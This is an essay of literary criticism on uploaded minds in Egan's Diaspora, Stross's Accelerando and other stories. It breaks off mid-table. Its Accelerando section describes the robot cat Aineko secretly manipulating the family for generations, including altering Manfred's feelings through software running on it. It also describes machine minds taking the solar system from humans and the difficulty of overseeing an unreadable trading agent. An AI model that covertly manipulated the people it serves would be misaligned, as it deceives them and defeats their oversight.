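A character in Carter-Zimmerman asks of all the kinds of mind people could now become, "Can we explore it without losing our way?" One citizen, Hermann, has been exploring since the Introdus and has rebuilt his personality so often that he describes himself as his own great-great-grandchild. Egan's remedy for such value drift is the outlook, software that citizens install to set their values or keep them stable. On a long voyage between stars, most passengers suspend themselves, but a group called the Star Puppies stay awake the whole way. Their outlooks keep them sane by making them delight in the universe around them.

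After watching a disaster kill most of the fleshers, Inoshiro installs an outlook that stops ver caring about the physical world. Reboil's *Diaspora (novel)*, a page of reading notes, describes this as a conversion to Buddhism and a permanent loss of the will to strive. Yatima finds out and asks Inoshiro to come to Carter-Zimmerman, where people do care about the physical world, but the outlook has removed any reason Inoshiro might have had to go.

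Inoshiro was in shock when ve chose the outlook, and the self who made that choice no longer exists to reconsider it. Any later review would fall to a mind that the outlook has already adjusted, and that mind is content. Inoshiro's earlier self isn't a much better judge, because the values ve brought to the decision came from an upbringing and from trait codes that vis five parents, or chance, had settled before ve could think. People with bodies don't choose their first values either, but a human convert can have doubts, or old friends who keep arguing. Such an outlook reinforces itself against both, so it can stop values from drifting, but it protects bad decisions as well as good ones.

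Dynamic Subspace's *Artificial Self-Creation in the Science Fiction of Greg Egan* (2014) compares the novel with Egan's short story "Axiomatic" and discusses whether a permanent change of this kind is reckless or inspired. It stresses that his characters choose the change freely. Inoshiro did, which is why Yatima can only ask. The permanence seems to be the reckless part. The Star Puppies' outlooks serve a voyage that will end, so their former values could be restored and taken into account, but Inoshiro made no such arrangement.

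Outlooks also change whole societies. LoPilato notes that after the disaster many citizens reprogram themselves to value only pleasure and their private worlds. Yatima leaves Konishi in dismay. If the citizens who still care about the outside move to polises that share their concern, those who stay have fewer people to argue with.

### The bridgers and the clones

The fleshers' minds have also drifted, through changes to their genes. The newsletter Sharpen Your Axe quotes a scene in which Liana, who lives in a colony near the ruins of Atlanta, explains this to two visitors from Konishi. Some exuberants altered themselves to live in the sea, which required new instincts. Others gave themselves an intuitive grasp of genetics or the weather, and some changed their brains only to see what would happen. Groups now divide the world into different categories and care about different things, so translation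 software barely helps. The ancestors of the dream apes went furthest and removed most of their capacity for language. Their descendants couldn't undo the change even if they wanted to, and Liana doubts that they know where they came from.

Her own people, the bridgers, are trying to fill the gaps. They make small genetic changes in every generation, in a different direction for each child, so the colony spreads out evenly and never splits into camps. Two bridgers may hardly understand each other, but each has a circle of people they can talk to, and the circles overlap enough that a message can pass between any two members through at most four others. Rynn extends this figure to every thinking creature on Earth, which is too optimistic. Another bridger warns that a chain to the most remote exuberants would take time to set up.

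The scheme is attractive because nobody has to change back. It is also fragile, because a translation through four people can lose a good deal of meaning, and the chain needs living people at every step, including some who are useful to the others mainly as intermediaries.

Orlando Venetti, Liana's partner and a leader of the colony, later becomes a citizen, which allows him to clone himself. When his expedition meets aliens whom nobody can understand, he makes a series of clones, each with a slightly different mind from the last, until one can talk to the aliens. This doesn't take generations of children, but it does require Orlando to create versions of himself that he can't talk to directly.

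Citizens routinely clone themselves, and Yee mentions that clones can sometimes merge again. The Carter-Zimmerman polis sends a thousand copies of itself to different stars, so a single traveller may have a thousand separate lives. According to a passage on Goodreads' *Diaspora Quotes*, some citizens instead propose a single self spread across thousands of stars, with its thinking slowed by the speed of light.

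Orlando's son Paolo decides to end his life in another universe because he has found what he came for and believes his clones have lived out the rest. Yatima agrees that nothing has been lost. The critic at The New Atlantis leaves readers to judge that claim, but objects to Paolo's assumption that life has no value once it offers nothing new. The claim about clones is doubtful too. Durham could say that deleting one of two identical Copies destroyed no memory, because they had seen the same things, but Paolo's clones parted from him long ago and don't have the memories he has gathered since. Merging with a clone might have saved those memories, but he has left all his clones behind in the old universe.

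### Two years in a day

A citizen can run about 800 times faster than a flesher. The date heading the novel's first chapter fits this figure. It is given as some 23.4 trillion tau, or subjective seconds, since the start of 2065, which is 741,000 subjective years in 910 calendar years. Egan's richest Copies, by contrast, ran seventeen times slower than the people outside.

| Calendar time | Subjective time for a citizen at full speed | Example |
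|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 13 minutes 20 seconds | A flesher pauses in mid-sentence |
| 1 day | 2.2 years | A flesher sleeps on a decision |
| 4 days | 8.8 years | The longest warning before the disaster |
| 21 years | 16,800 years | The gap between Yatima's two visits to Atlanta |

The outside world seems very fast to a Copy and almost still to a citizen running at full speed. The young orphan comes across a live view of lions in East Africa, which looks frozen, and soon moves on. Citizens can slow down whenever they like, but the 800-to-one difference in speed is a strong reason not to, and most have almost nothing to do with the fleshers. When Yatima and Inoshiro first visit Atlanta, they borrow abandoned gleisner bodies and live at flesher speed.

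### The burst

By 2975 the fleshers have lost their place in the world, though nobody took it from them. Most of humanity chose to leave, the gleisners went into space, and no citizen wants a flesher's land or job. The fleshers still have the Earth, and Rynn points out that the people of Atlanta don't age and can easily alter themselves. But the fleshers' safety now depends on decisions that others make elsewhere. In the first chapter, the gleisners fire a laser at an asteroid that might hit the Earth in 300,000 years, while citizens watch for entertainment. Inoshiro jokes that one slip would kill the fleshers painfully, then reassures the orphan that Konishi has backups all over the solar system.

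Twenty-one years after the visit to Atlanta, Karpal, a gleisner astronomer on the Moon, finds that two neutron stars are about to collide, seven million years earlier than expected. Within four days, a burst of gamma rays will strip the Earth of its protection. Yatima and Inoshiro go back to warn the fleshers, who can upload themselves or at least take shelter. According to Greg Egan's website, they "meet suspicion and disbelief". At a conference of fleshers, a static diplomat encourages the idea that the visitors have come to trick or force everyone into the polises.

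The citizens have almost nine subjective years to plan an evacuation, but their speed doesn't help them persuade anyone, because whoever goes to Atlanta has to talk at the pace of the people there. The bridgers, the best interpreters on the planet, have already said that their longest chains can't be ready at short notice.

The fleshers have some grounds for doubt. According to a later post in Rynn's thread, they and the polises had cut the links between their networks after abuses on both sides. Now two strangers in borrowed bodies are asking them to let machines take them apart, based on measurements they can't check themselves. Refusing to upload on those terms is defensible, but refusing to take shelter is harder to excuse, since they would have lost little by doing so if the warning had proved false.

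The burst destroys the atmosphere's protection and causes a mass extinction. The polises and the gleisners survive because their hardware can withstand radiation. Liana dies, and Yatima uses the Introdus machines on the mortally wounded Orlando. Over the next few years, citizens and gleisners offer the same escape to other survivors who are starving or suffocating.

### Whose side the book is on

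All The Tropes' *Diaspora*, a page on a fan-written wiki, complains that the early chapters treat the conflict between citizens and fleshers so one-sidedly that Egan seems to want to be the Ayn Rand of transhumanism. The plot partly supports this complaint, since the people who distrust uploading are wrong about the burst and most of them die from it. Their main spokesman is also paranoid. Even Call to Reason, which admires the book, describes the unmodified statics as the most dangerous of the fleshers, subject to every human phobia.

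Egan also shows the citizens' failings. They too had accepted the forecast of seven million years, and they were saved by tougher hardware and backups, not a better theory. Inoshiro's joke about the laser becomes horrible in hindsight, and ve can't bear what the burst does. Konishi's contempt for the physical world looks foolish afterwards, and Yatima gives it up. The method that finally reaches the aliens comes from the fleshers of Atlanta. The expedition also learns that a greater danger is coming, which the polises can't survive by staying where they are. The narrator praises the Transmuters, the older travellers whose trail the expedition follows, for leaving whole worlds and galaxies as they found them.

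These passages rebut the claim that Egan thinks citizens are wiser or kinder than fleshers, but his choice of disaster still gives citizens an advantage. Gamma rays kill living tissue but leave hardened machines intact. If the disaster had been a fault in the software that every polis shares, it could have killed the citizens and left the fleshers unharmed. In that case, the diplomat who told people to keep their bodies would have saved their lives.

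## Charles Stross's Accelerando: copies, debts and an economy without people

In *Accelerando*, Stross (2005) supposes that machine minds will want every planet they can reach, because planets are raw material for computers. The software minds of *Diaspora*, by contrast, have so little use for the Earth that they leave it to the fleshers. Stross's novel follows one family from about 2010 to a time when no human can live near the Sun. Manfred Macx gives his inventions away, and the people he has made rich support him out of gratitude. Pamela, his fiancée and later his ex-wife, works for the American tax authorities. Their daughter Amber sends a copy of herself to the stars.

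Stross spent five years on *Accelerando*. According to his publication history at the front of the book, parts of it first appeared as nine stories in *Asimov's Science Fiction* between June 2001 and December 2004, in the same order as the chapters. Ace published the novel in New York on 5 July 2005, and Orbit followed in London in August. Stross also released the text for free, under a licence that lets anyone share it if they credit him and don't change or sell it.

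| Chapter | In *Asimov's* | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Lobsters" | June 2001 | Uploaded lobsters ask Manfred for refuge |
| 2. "Troubadour" | Oct/Nov 2001 | Manfred builds thousands of companies that run themselves |
| 3. "Tourist" | Feb 2002 | A thief takes Manfred's computer glasses, and much of his memory goes with them |
| 4. "Halo" | June 2002 | Amber escapes from her mother to Jupiter |
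| 5. "Router" | Sept 2002 | Amber's copy travels to a nearby brown dwarf |
| 6. "Nightfall" | April 2003 | Aliens revive the copy |
| 7. "Curator" | Dec 2003 | The copy comes home and meets her other self's son |
| 8. "Elector" | Oct/Nov 2004 | People reconstructed from old records crowd into Saturn's cities |
| 9. "Survivor" | Dec 2004 | The family, now living between the stars, finds out about its cat |

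### The lobsters' contract

In "Lobsters", a courier in Amsterdam hands Manfred a disposable phone. The caller speaks broken English, learned from *Teletubbies* and *Sesame Street*, with a Russian accent, and wants to defect. Manfred takes the caller for a leftover spy program and throws the phone into a canal. When the caller reaches him again the next day, he learns that he is talking to lobsters.

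Researchers working for Jim Bezier, a rich man with a brain tumour, have scanned California spiny lobsters one nerve cell at a time, by the method Moravec described. The uploads woke up inside a cluster of processors and absorbed an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, which gave them language and some self-awareness. Then they broke into the website of the Moscow Windows NT User Group and began looking for a way to get as far as possible from human beings before the Singularity.

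On the first call, Manfred suggests that the caller post its mind on a file-sharing network, where nobody could delete it. "Am not open source!" it answers in alarm. The lobsters understand the danger of theft that Hanson described, since anyone who could download them could also run them.

Manfred eventually finds the uploaded lobsters a job. Bob Franklin, an investor who specialises in "extropian investment fields", wants to build a self-copying factory on a lump of ice and rock in the outer solar system. The trip will last fifty years. Human crews cost too much, and Franklin doubts that anyone can write a good enough artificial mind within the decade. The lobsters are cheap and already exist. In Hanson's forecast, uploads prosper until purpose-built minds become affordable, and the lobsters are hired during that period.

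Franklin assumes he can buy the lobsters, but Manfred insists on a contract of employment, and the two men argue about it in a bar. To Franklin the lobsters are "just software", and poor software, some ten million nerve cells connected to a syntax engine and a bad database. Manfred doesn't claim they are equal to human beings, but he warns Franklin that other people will call him just software too once he is an upload. Six other companies are working on uploading, and none has thought about the legal status of what it will produce. Manfred expects the first human uploads within a couple of years, and whatever Franklin does now will set the precedent.

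Manfred's warning answers only one of Franklin's two reasons. If lobsters have no rights because they are software, human uploads have none either. But a court could also decide that ten million nerve cells are too few for a person, and so reject the lobsters' claim while still protecting Franklin, just as the law already treats lobsters and people differently. Manfred doesn't rely on persuasion alone. That morning he patented the use of lobster-derived pilots for spacecraft and gave the rights to a foundation, so Franklin can't go ahead without his consent. Because of that patent, the lobsters become the first uploads to be treated as citizens.

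Before Franklin talks of buying the lobsters, Pamela mentions that Bezier has moved on to cats. He hoped to settle a thirty-million-dollar tax bill by giving the Pentagon uploaded kittens to steer its bombs, with each target altered to look like a mouse. Manfred asks her how she would like to wake up a thousand times inside a bomb, only to die again. She replies that the kittens are only uploads and that somebody could always restart them on another machine. Vines defended his repeated experiments in *Permutation City* in much the same way, and her reply has the same weakness. A backup preserves the kitten's memories up to the scan, but the copy in the bomb still dies.

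Pamela has a better argument, which is that thirty million dollars would pay for a hundred pensioners' nursing care for life. She is thinking of people who need money now, while Manfred is thinking of minds that hardly exist yet, and neither persuades the other. At the end of the chapter she leaves a dead kitten in a box outside his hotel room. It is the latest of several, which he had blamed on a madman.

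### Companies without employees

Three years later, in "Troubadour", Manfred has more than sixteen thousand companies and no staff. Each company has three directors, all of them companies, and is a director of three more. When an American lawyer telephones to ask who runs one of the companies, Manfred names three others. The companies' regulations are computer programs. Directors send instructions, including orders to pass on further instructions, and together the companies calculate who should get what, as a state planning office would. Stross compares the companies to the cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which a few simple rules produce elaborate moving patterns.

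The lawyer, who represents Pamela in her divorce from Manfred, strikes back with automated lawsuits, one every sixteen seconds, or about 5,400 a day. Some are for age discrimination at companies that have no employees, and in one the plaintiff blames lasers in orbit for a pet chihuahua's barking. Manfred escapes by giving the companies the rights to a large stock of twentieth-century music. The companies, which now number 1,048,575, trade the rights so quickly that each song stays with one company for a twentieth of a second. Manfred signs his share of the profits over to Pamela, who can't collect them without the gangsters who now run the record business. The pension fund of the Italian Communist Party gains control of the network.

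Most of this is farce, but it also shows how the first people in the novel lose economic power. Courts and tax offices work at human speed and need somebody to hold responsible, while software companies can present a different owner each time they check. In a similar case in "Lobsters", the fragments of a broken-up Microsoft create and swap subsidiaries so fast that by the time a tax demand arrives, the company that owed the money no longer exists, although the same people are still doing the same work at the same desks in Mumbai.

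Pamela expects that in ten years about thirty per cent of Americans will be retired or will have lost their livelihoods to technology, and she wants to know who will support them. Manfred says cheerfully that humans will be obsolete as economic units within a couple more decades, and that he only wants to make everybody rich before it happens. But he has spent the chapter showing how to keep wealth where nobody can tax it. If such companies became the norm, total wealth could multiply without ever reaching the pensioners.

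The best critic of the scheme is Gianni Vittoria, a former economics minister and professor of Marxist economics, to whom Manfred offers it as a planning system for Italy. Gianni admires it but turns it down. He says companies that need no human beings are fine, but they must not direct human beings, or Manfred will have enslaved people to an abstract machine. Manfred retorts that the market is an abstract machine too, and a bad one. Gianni concedes that the market is wasteful, but he thinks people put up with it because it gives them the illusion of free will, and that a society growing by more than twenty per cent a year can tolerate some waste.

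Gianni proposes to remove necessities from the economy one at a time. Nobody pays for air, and he sees no reason to charge uploads for processor time, since he expects them to become the backbone of the economy. In *Permutation City*, Peer stopped running for ten hours because a weather project had outbid him. Gianni's rule would have kept him running. But the rule works only if somebody has enough computers to honour it and enough power to stop others taking them.

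Gianni also suggests that the network could protect artificial minds and uploads, which will need somewhere to hide from lawsuits once they exist. The lobsters could have used such a shelter, but it would work just as well for a company with nobody inside it.

### Amber's copies

In "Halo", Amber is eleven, several million euros in debt and about to leave for Jupiter, where she will spend years working off what she owes. The debt is part of a legal scheme in which a company registered in Yemen holds her as a slave, a trust owns the company, and Amber will inherit the trust when she comes of age. Amber does not see this as exactly slavery, and until she inherits, it prevents her mother from getting her back.

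Amber later rules the Ring Imperium, a small state in orbit around Jupiter. She stays there while an upload of her sets out with an uploaded crew aboard the *Field Circus*, a ship the size of a drinks can with a sail driven by the Imperium's lasers. They reach a brown dwarf three light-years away, orbited by an alien communications device called the router. The crew send copies of themselves through it and leave stored snapshots on the ship, with a timer to restart them if the copies fail to return. Three years after they arrive, the Imperium's lasers shut down without warning, leaving the ship no way home. By then Amber exists as a woman at Jupiter, a traveller in the alien network and a stored file on the ship.

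In "Nightfall" the traveller, Amber, wakes in a stone bedroom with a white screen where the view should be. A voice, which Stross calls a ghost, offers her coffee and tells her that she has been dead for about a third of a million years. The ghost's makers have revived her several times before, and each of those copies died alone. When she arrived, they banked her as an investment in "human species futures", and she is valuable because she is nearly the only human in the public archives. They have restarted her now because an alien that came with her is disrupting their trade. They offer her credit, a private reality and her freedom if she stops it.

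Hanson imagined thieves who would run a stolen mind as a slave, but Amber's captors mostly keep her switched off because she is worth more to them as an asset than as a worker. She can't copy herself or change the room as she could on her own ship, and she can't tell whether anything the ghost says is true. The third of a million years cannot have passed on Earth, because her mother is still alive when she gets home. Years earlier, Manfred had offered to insure the lobsters by beaming a copy of them towards the Andromeda galaxy, where astronomers thought they had found signs of intelligence, without asking what the recipients might want with it.

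Sadeq, the crew's Muslim cleric, wakes in a palace full of banquets and beautiful women, and concludes that somebody has stolen his soul. He reasons that a paradise this crude must be a fake, and he doesn't believe he is dead. He spends every night in a bare room trying to work out whether he is in hell. His captors have given him everything they think he wants, but they also control all his evidence, so he can judge the palace only by his own idea of what a real heaven would be like.

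In "Curator", the traveller returns to the solar system and finds that her other self has gone, leaving a grown son, Sirhan, whose father is the Sadeq who stayed behind. The other self also left debts, and her creditors are interested in the traveller, who has the same name and memories.

Suppose that Amber borrowed a million before the launch and ten million after it. The traveller remembers signing for the first loan and had as much use of the money as anyone, but she knew nothing about the second. The simplest rule would make both Ambers liable for the first loan and only the one who stayed liable for the second. A creditor would object that this makes fraud easy, because a borrower could send a copy somewhere safe with all her skills and let the other go bankrupt. Hanson suggests holding every copy responsible and spreading the cost through insurance. That would prevent the fraud, but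 it would also bill the traveller for decisions she could not have prevented from three light-years away. A court might do better to charge each copy for what she received. The traveller would still owe something, since the Imperium paid to run the lasers that pushed her ship.

Inheritance also depends on whether the traveller is Amber. If she is, Amber is alive and Sirhan has nothing to inherit. If she is somebody else, she has no claim on the estate, but the creditors have no claim on her. A creditor who wants her to pay while treating the estate as a dead woman's has to assume both that she is Amber and that she isn't.

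The family has no such rule. The Amber who travelled never married Sadeq or had a child. Sirhan resents the mother who brought him up, and the woman in front of him can't apologise for his upbringing or defend herself, because she wasn't there. Durham's Copy suffered because his original had made a decision for him, but Amber and her crew chose to go. She also grew up thinking of such journeys as ordinary, so waking up as a copy hardly troubles her. Her difficulties come from what the other Amber did after they parted, which no consent before the scan could have covered.

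### Economics 2.0

While the traveller is away, the economy stops needing people. The literary scholar Marszalski (2021) traces this change in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models in the Wake of Trans/Posthuman*. He starts with Manfred's "agalmic" way of life. He finds the word in an essay by Robert Levin, who used it for the study of goods that are not scarce. For example, a programmer who gives away software loses nothing and gains users who report its faults. Manfred expects the whole economy to work this way within a decade.

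People get richer for a time. Bangladesh, where former rice farmers now harvest plastics, is a generation away from overtaking Japan. But by the 2070s, eleven billion people share the solar system with several kinds of mind that think better than they do. The last great human trading empire, run from Hong Kong, has collapsed, and a set of algorithms for allocating resources, which everyone calls Economics 2.0, has replaced capitalism.

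Stross explains little about how Economics 2.0 works, and the best clue is a passage in "Elector". Money stands in for the things people want, and a financial option does so at one further remove. Economics 2.0 uses neither, and its participants trade directly on detailed descriptions of their own desires and of what each experience is worth to them. To take part, a mind would have to expose its wants in a form that others could calculate with, and rearrange those wants as fast as offers came in.

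Sirhan explains why human minds can't do this. Some people uploaded themselves early on to keep up. They could run fast and make copies, but their minds still had human limits at any speed. Others accepted extensions that let them take full part. According to Sirhan, these "break their narrative chain of consciousness" and replace it with a record of bids and requests passing between software agents. The result is efficient, but he doesn't consider it a conscious human being. He adds that a person who lost a job under capitalism could try to retrain, but nobody can retrain as a seagull.

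In *Permutation City*, Peer repeatedly replaces his wishes but is always there to enjoy the new ones. The people Sirhan describes no longer exist as individuals, because their values have split into separate agents, each with something to buy or sell, rather than simply drifting. Moravec hoped that uploading would let people keep pace with machines, but in *Accelerando* it does so for only a few years. Marszalski connects this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that competition could eliminate minds that spend effort on love, humour, art and conversation, if those pleasures no longer help them compete.

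He calls the novel dystopian and takes Sirhan's account as Stross's own forecast, though Stross may not have argued for it. Sirhan offers a comparison with a seagull and describes the outcome, but he doesn't explain why efficient trade should require a mind to lose its sense of being one person, or why an engineer couldn't design an extension that preserved that sense.

The early chapters don't establish the technical claims either. In "Lobsters", factories turn out 250,000 computer boards a day, each with about a tenth of the lowest estimate of a brain's power, while 50,000 babies are born. The boards add half as much thinking power as the babies, and the narrator expects them to take the lead in fourteen months. In "Troubadour", set three years later, the crossover is still ten months off, although a single chip is now some 300,000 times as powerful as one of the old boards. These figures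 give the story its pace but are not a sound basis for dating anything, though some readers later treated the novel as a forecast. Manfred's planning network is supposed to outperform the free market, but in "Troubadour" it only hides the ownership of some songs.

There is also a standard objection from economics. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still benefits from employing him, because it gives her more time for surgery. By the same reasoning, people could go on trading with minds that are better than they are at everything, so being worse at every task doesn't by itself make them destitute.

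But the secretary has to eat, and if his upkeep costs more than his typing brings in, the surgeon will let him go. If somebody else can make better use of his food, he may not be able to buy any. Stross prepares for this kind of displacement in the first chapter, when Manfred, over drinks in Amsterdam, urges Franklin to dismantle the Moon and Mars and turn them into computers. Swarms of processors would surround the Sun in nested shells, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it, an arrangement known as a Matrioshka brain after the Russian dolls. Manfred says that "if it isn't thinking, it isn't working," and wants to judge the solar system by how much computing each milligram does.

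By that standard, a wheat field and its farmer are both a waste of matter and sunlight. Manfred assumes that the new computers will process "our thoughts". By the time of "Elector", other minds have dismantled most of the inner planets, as he advised, but the thoughts being processed aren't human. The conversion of the solar system into computers seems to show that energy and computing power are still scarce in this economy, since nobody takes a planet apart for material they already have enough of. Marszalski instead gives the conversion as the reason they are no longer scarce. There is plenty for human needs but never enough for the machines, and if the machines can outbid or ignore everyone else, people lose the land they live on.

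This explanation doesn't depend on Sirhan's theory of consciousness. It requires only minds that can use matter more profitably than people can, and property rights too weak to stop them from taking it. The chapters about self-running companies, with their fleeting owners and helpless courts, show how such rights might weaken. But this doesn't explain why people couldn't share in the gains. Somebody who owned a small part of Mars could hire a machine mind to trade for her and live on the proceeds, much as people who can't read a balance sheet hire fund managers.

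### The Vile Offspring

Humans call the minds that now own the inner solar system the Vile Offspring. Marszalski describes them as a mixture of self-organising artificial intelligence and people who merged themselves with machines. Manfred's automated companies are also among their ancestors. Some of the Offspring were once people who took the extensions, so humans and uploads lost their place partly to their own former friends, not to an army of robots that was built from scratch and turned on its makers.

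For a while the outer planets are still safe, which Stross explains by the speed of light. Minds that think very fast and trade constantly lose a great deal by moving apart, because every message takes longer, so they crowd around the Sun, where the energy is. Uploads and people with bodies settle in cities that float in Saturn's atmosphere.

The Offspring then start sending them people. A leaflet in "Elector" explains to new arrivals that they are not who they think they are. The Offspring take the writings of a well-documented historical figure and the genes of that person's living relatives, and work out a mind that could have produced those writings. They run the mind through its life, for reasons nobody on Saturn knows, then transmit it to charities there, which give it a body. The leaflet says that the newcomer has never been alive before and that all their memories, including any of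 dying, are false.

These people were reconstructed from records rather than scanned, so they are not uploads. A scan copies whatever was in the brain, even what nobody understood, but a reconstruction contains only what the records imply, with invention filling the gaps. The law on Saturn therefore gives the newcomers freedom but no right to the dead person's identity or property. This is sensible for the heirs, who could otherwise face claims from any number of reconstructed ancestors, but it is harder on a newcomer who clearly remembers a marriage and a house and must start again without them. Amber's memories are real, yet creditors pursue her for debts she never ran up.

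Saturn still gives them free food, water, air, power, housing, plain clothing and old entertainment, and they pay for everything else. This puts into practice Gianni's plan to take necessities out of the economy, though Marszalski quotes the list without making the connection. The leaflet also warns newcomers against financial contracts with anyone who runs Economics 2.0, comparing them to giving bank details to the son of a Nigerian finance minister. The comparison suggests a better explanation for displacement than Sirhan's, which is that people who can't understand a contract can't tell a good one from a swindle, so their safest course is to sign nothing and stay poor.

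Marszalski treats the colony as the novel's solution, in which people keep out of Economics 2.0, borrow some of its improvements and build something like what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top. The comparison doesn't fit. A singleton could restrain dangerous competitors because none would be as strong, whereas Saturn's cities survive beside neighbours who could take them apart for parts. Later, in "Survivor", the whole solar system is off limits, and Stross moves the surviving humans to places such as New Japan, a spinning diamond cylinder a hundred trillion kilometres (about ten and a half light-years) from the wreckage of the Earth.

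Being an upload makes little difference among the refugees. Members of Amber's crew lived as software for years and then took new bodies, and others have gone back and forth. Egan's fleshers and citizens, by contrast, lived at such different speeds that they could hardly hold a conversation. Stross's people, in either form, are too slow and too attached to being themselves to compete with the Offspring. Manfred foresaw this in "Lobsters" when he decided to help, thinking that some day he too would be a lobster, waving his pincers in a world too complicated for him.

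### Aineko

Aineko, the family's cat, is one mind that can cope with both worlds. She begins as a Sony robot pet, which Manfred upgrades in his spare time with extra neural networks. When he finds one of the dead kittens with its brain scooped out, the sight of Aineko embarrasses him, because she is so lifelike that she might almost contain the kitten's stolen brain map. By "Troubadour", Pamela has also worked on the cat, using her knowledge of feline anatomy. It is hard to say whether Aineko is an artificial mind built from scratch or partly an upload, and the same is true of the lobsters, with their borrowed expert system.

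In "Survivor" the family learns that the cat has been manipulating them for generations. Stross, who has since called the book a horror story, planted some of the evidence early, in "Troubadour". Much of Manfred's thinking in that chapter takes place outside his skull, in a cloud of software agents he calls his metacortex. It runs on whatever processors are nearby, including the cat. While he sleeps, the metacortex stimulates his brain to cure him of his desire for Pamela. The treatment appears to work. By the end of the chapter, he feels nothing when she walks in wearing a dress chosen to affect him. He has also stopped having ideas, and he wonders whether he needed her hold over him to invent anything.

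He suspects that some outside influence has come between him and his wife, and at times he feels like a puppet. But he tells himself it is too early for anyone to be breaking into other people's extended minds. During the treatment, Aineko lies on the pillow beside him, purring and watching.

Manfred could not have said how much of the change in his feelings was his own doing, even without the cat. He wanted the divorce to hurt less, and his software could make that happen. Because part of that software runs on the cat, which has its own plans, his feelings could change in the same way whether he or the cat wanted it. Egan's Inoshiro at least knew which outlook ve was installing. Manfred never sees the changes being made, and he has to judge them with a mind they have already altered.

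Aineko's history also suggests why the owner of a piece of Mars might not be able to live on a hired machine's earnings. Manfred bought the cat, improved it and let it into his thoughts, and for decades he mistook its purposes for a pet's habits. A human who hired a mind clever enough to trade in Economics 2.0 would have the same trouble supervising it. She could compare its results with those of other agents, but she couldn't follow the market they all worked in or check their explanations for losses.

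## Other stories of uploaded minds, 1990–2005

Manfred does much of his thinking on hardware outside his skull. In Egan's "Learning to Be Me", almost everyone has such hardware inside their skull from childhood, and they joke about it by the age of twelve.

### The jewel

*Learning to Be Me* (Egan, 1995) describes a small crystal computer called the jewel, which receives the same sights, sounds and sensations as the brain it sits in. A second device, the teacher, compares the jewel's thoughts with the brain's and makes small changes to the jewel whenever they differ. When people reach their early thirties and the brain begins to decline, surgeons connect the jewel to the body and switch off the teacher. For a week they check that the brain and the jewel are sending out the same signals. Then they replace the brain with a spongy substitute that uses oxygen and glucose but can't think. *Interzone*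 first published the story in July 1990, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction.

The narrator changes his mind about the jewel every few years. At fourteen he thinks of it as a spare, like a second kidney. At sixteen he is in love, and sure that no machine could feel what he feels. At twenty-three he marries Daphne, who is afraid that the switch will kill her and leave a puppet in her place. He asks whether she would still be herself if a machine took over a small part of her brain after a stroke, then another part, and at what percentage she would stop being herself. She can't name one, but says the conclusion doesn't follow. He promises to switch on the same day as her, then runs away from the hospital. Daphne switches and writes to tell him that she is exactly the person she always was. The letter can't reassure him, because her jewel has spent decades learning to produce what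 she would write.

Moravec's surgery has the same weakness, because the patient's report that nothing has changed comes from whichever is controlling his mouth, the program or the brain tissue.

In Greg Egan's "Learning to Be Me" (1990), people carry a jewel, a computer in the head that learns to imitate the brain and eventually replaces it. Two months before his own operation, the narrator tries to order apples, but his finger moves to the pears. He assumes that the jewel has seized his body, then realizes that it can't have, because nobody has yet cut his nerves and rejoined them to it. He is the jewel. His brain has always controlled the body, and a device called the teacher kept his wishes in line with what the brain was doing until it broke down. This discovery also surprised readers on the Extropians list.

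If the surgeons find a mismatch they will correct it, which he considers murder. He tries and fails to imitate the brain, including its love for a woman he barely knows. He wakes from the switch sweating and trembling, but still nobody comes. A week later the brain is gone. He guesses that the hospital could either restart the teacher, erasing a satisfied customer and leaving a traumatised brain free to talk to lawyers, or delete the record and destroy the only witness. In the story, a quarter of a million people switch every day. If one switch in a thousand went wrong, 250 brains a day would die knowing what was happening to them. At one in a hundred thousand, two or three would, and each surviving jewel would have good reason to keep quiet.

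The jewel narrates Egan's story, and a narrator this frightened plainly has feelings. But Daphne wanted to know whether she would survive, and a jewel can have feelings without being her. An ordinary switch resembles Durham's deletion of one of two matched Copies, in which no separate memory was lost. The narrator's case is much closer to a killing, because he and the brain have had weeks of different experiences. By the end he thinks of the brain as a pale shadow and says he can't know whether its inner life was anything like his own, which is what he used to say about people with jewels.

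In a related story, "Closer", a couple who want to remove that uncertainty have their jewels gradually adjusted until, for a time, they are one person. Afterwards they separate because being together has become too much like being alone.

### Hostages and unpaid staff

In Egan's "A Kidnapping", a man receives a ransom demand with a video of his wife in distress, then rings home and finds that she is safe. She has always refused to be scanned, so the criminals have stolen his scan file instead and built a version of her from his memories. He understands this and pays anyway. Like the people whom the Vile Offspring send to Saturn, the hostage is a reconstruction with invented details filling the gaps, and she may not feel anything. The threat works even if she isn't conscious, because he can't be sure. Refusing to be scanned doesn't protect people from being copied this way if someone who knows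 them well has been scanned.

Charles Platt's *The Silicon Man* (1991) begins with an FBI agent who comes too close to a secret uploading project. Its scientists silence him by scanning him against his will. Platt coined the word "infomorph" for what the agent becomes, an intelligence held in a computer's memory. The agent is still a witness to the crime, but he sees, hears and says only what the scientists' machine allows.

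In Richard Morgan's *Altered Carbon* (2002), the theft of minds is an ordinary part of crime and punishment. People carry a recording device at the base of the skull, and a technician can move its contents into another body. The courts sentence criminals to years in storage, and their bodies go to whoever can pay. Takeshi Kovacs, a former soldier, is taken out of storage because Laurens Bancroft, a very rich man, wants him to investigate Bancroft's own death. Bancroft was restored from a backup that was as much as two days old, and he doesn't know whether someone shot him or he shot himself. Kovacs has little choice but to take the job, since Bancroft can send him back to storage.

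Backups make Bancroft hard to kill, but they don't protect poorer people, who may lose their bodies and be unable to afford equally good replacements. They also make torture worse. Interrogators put Kovacs in a simulated room and restart the session each time he dies. Catholics in the novel refuse to be revived, which makes them convenient victims because they will never testify about their own murders. Politicians are considering a law that would revive them as witnesses anyway. It would deter murderers but also establish that the state can run a person who has refused.

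Vernor Vinge's novella "The Cookie Monster" gives the fullest picture of uploads as labour. It appeared in *Analog* in 2003 and won a Hugo, according to Worlds Without End's *The Cookie Monster*. Dixie Mae Leigh, who used to flip burgers, is on her first day in customer support at a huge technology company. She is proud of the job and means to keep it, but when she gets an obscene e-mail that mentions a secret from her childhood, she storms off across the campus to find the sender.

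In one building she meets Ellen Garcia, a graduate student who has taken a one-day job marking exams. In another she meets a second Ellen Garcia, who has been analysing intercepted messages for a month and believes it is August. Everyone took the same recruitment test, given by a professor called Gerry Reich, and nobody remembers much between the test and the bus to work. They conclude that Reich uploaded them without asking. He runs each group for as long as its enthusiasm lasts, or until the work is done, then starts it again from the same recording.

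| Group | Length of one run | What they believe |
|---|---|---|
| Exam markers | One day | They will go home tonight |
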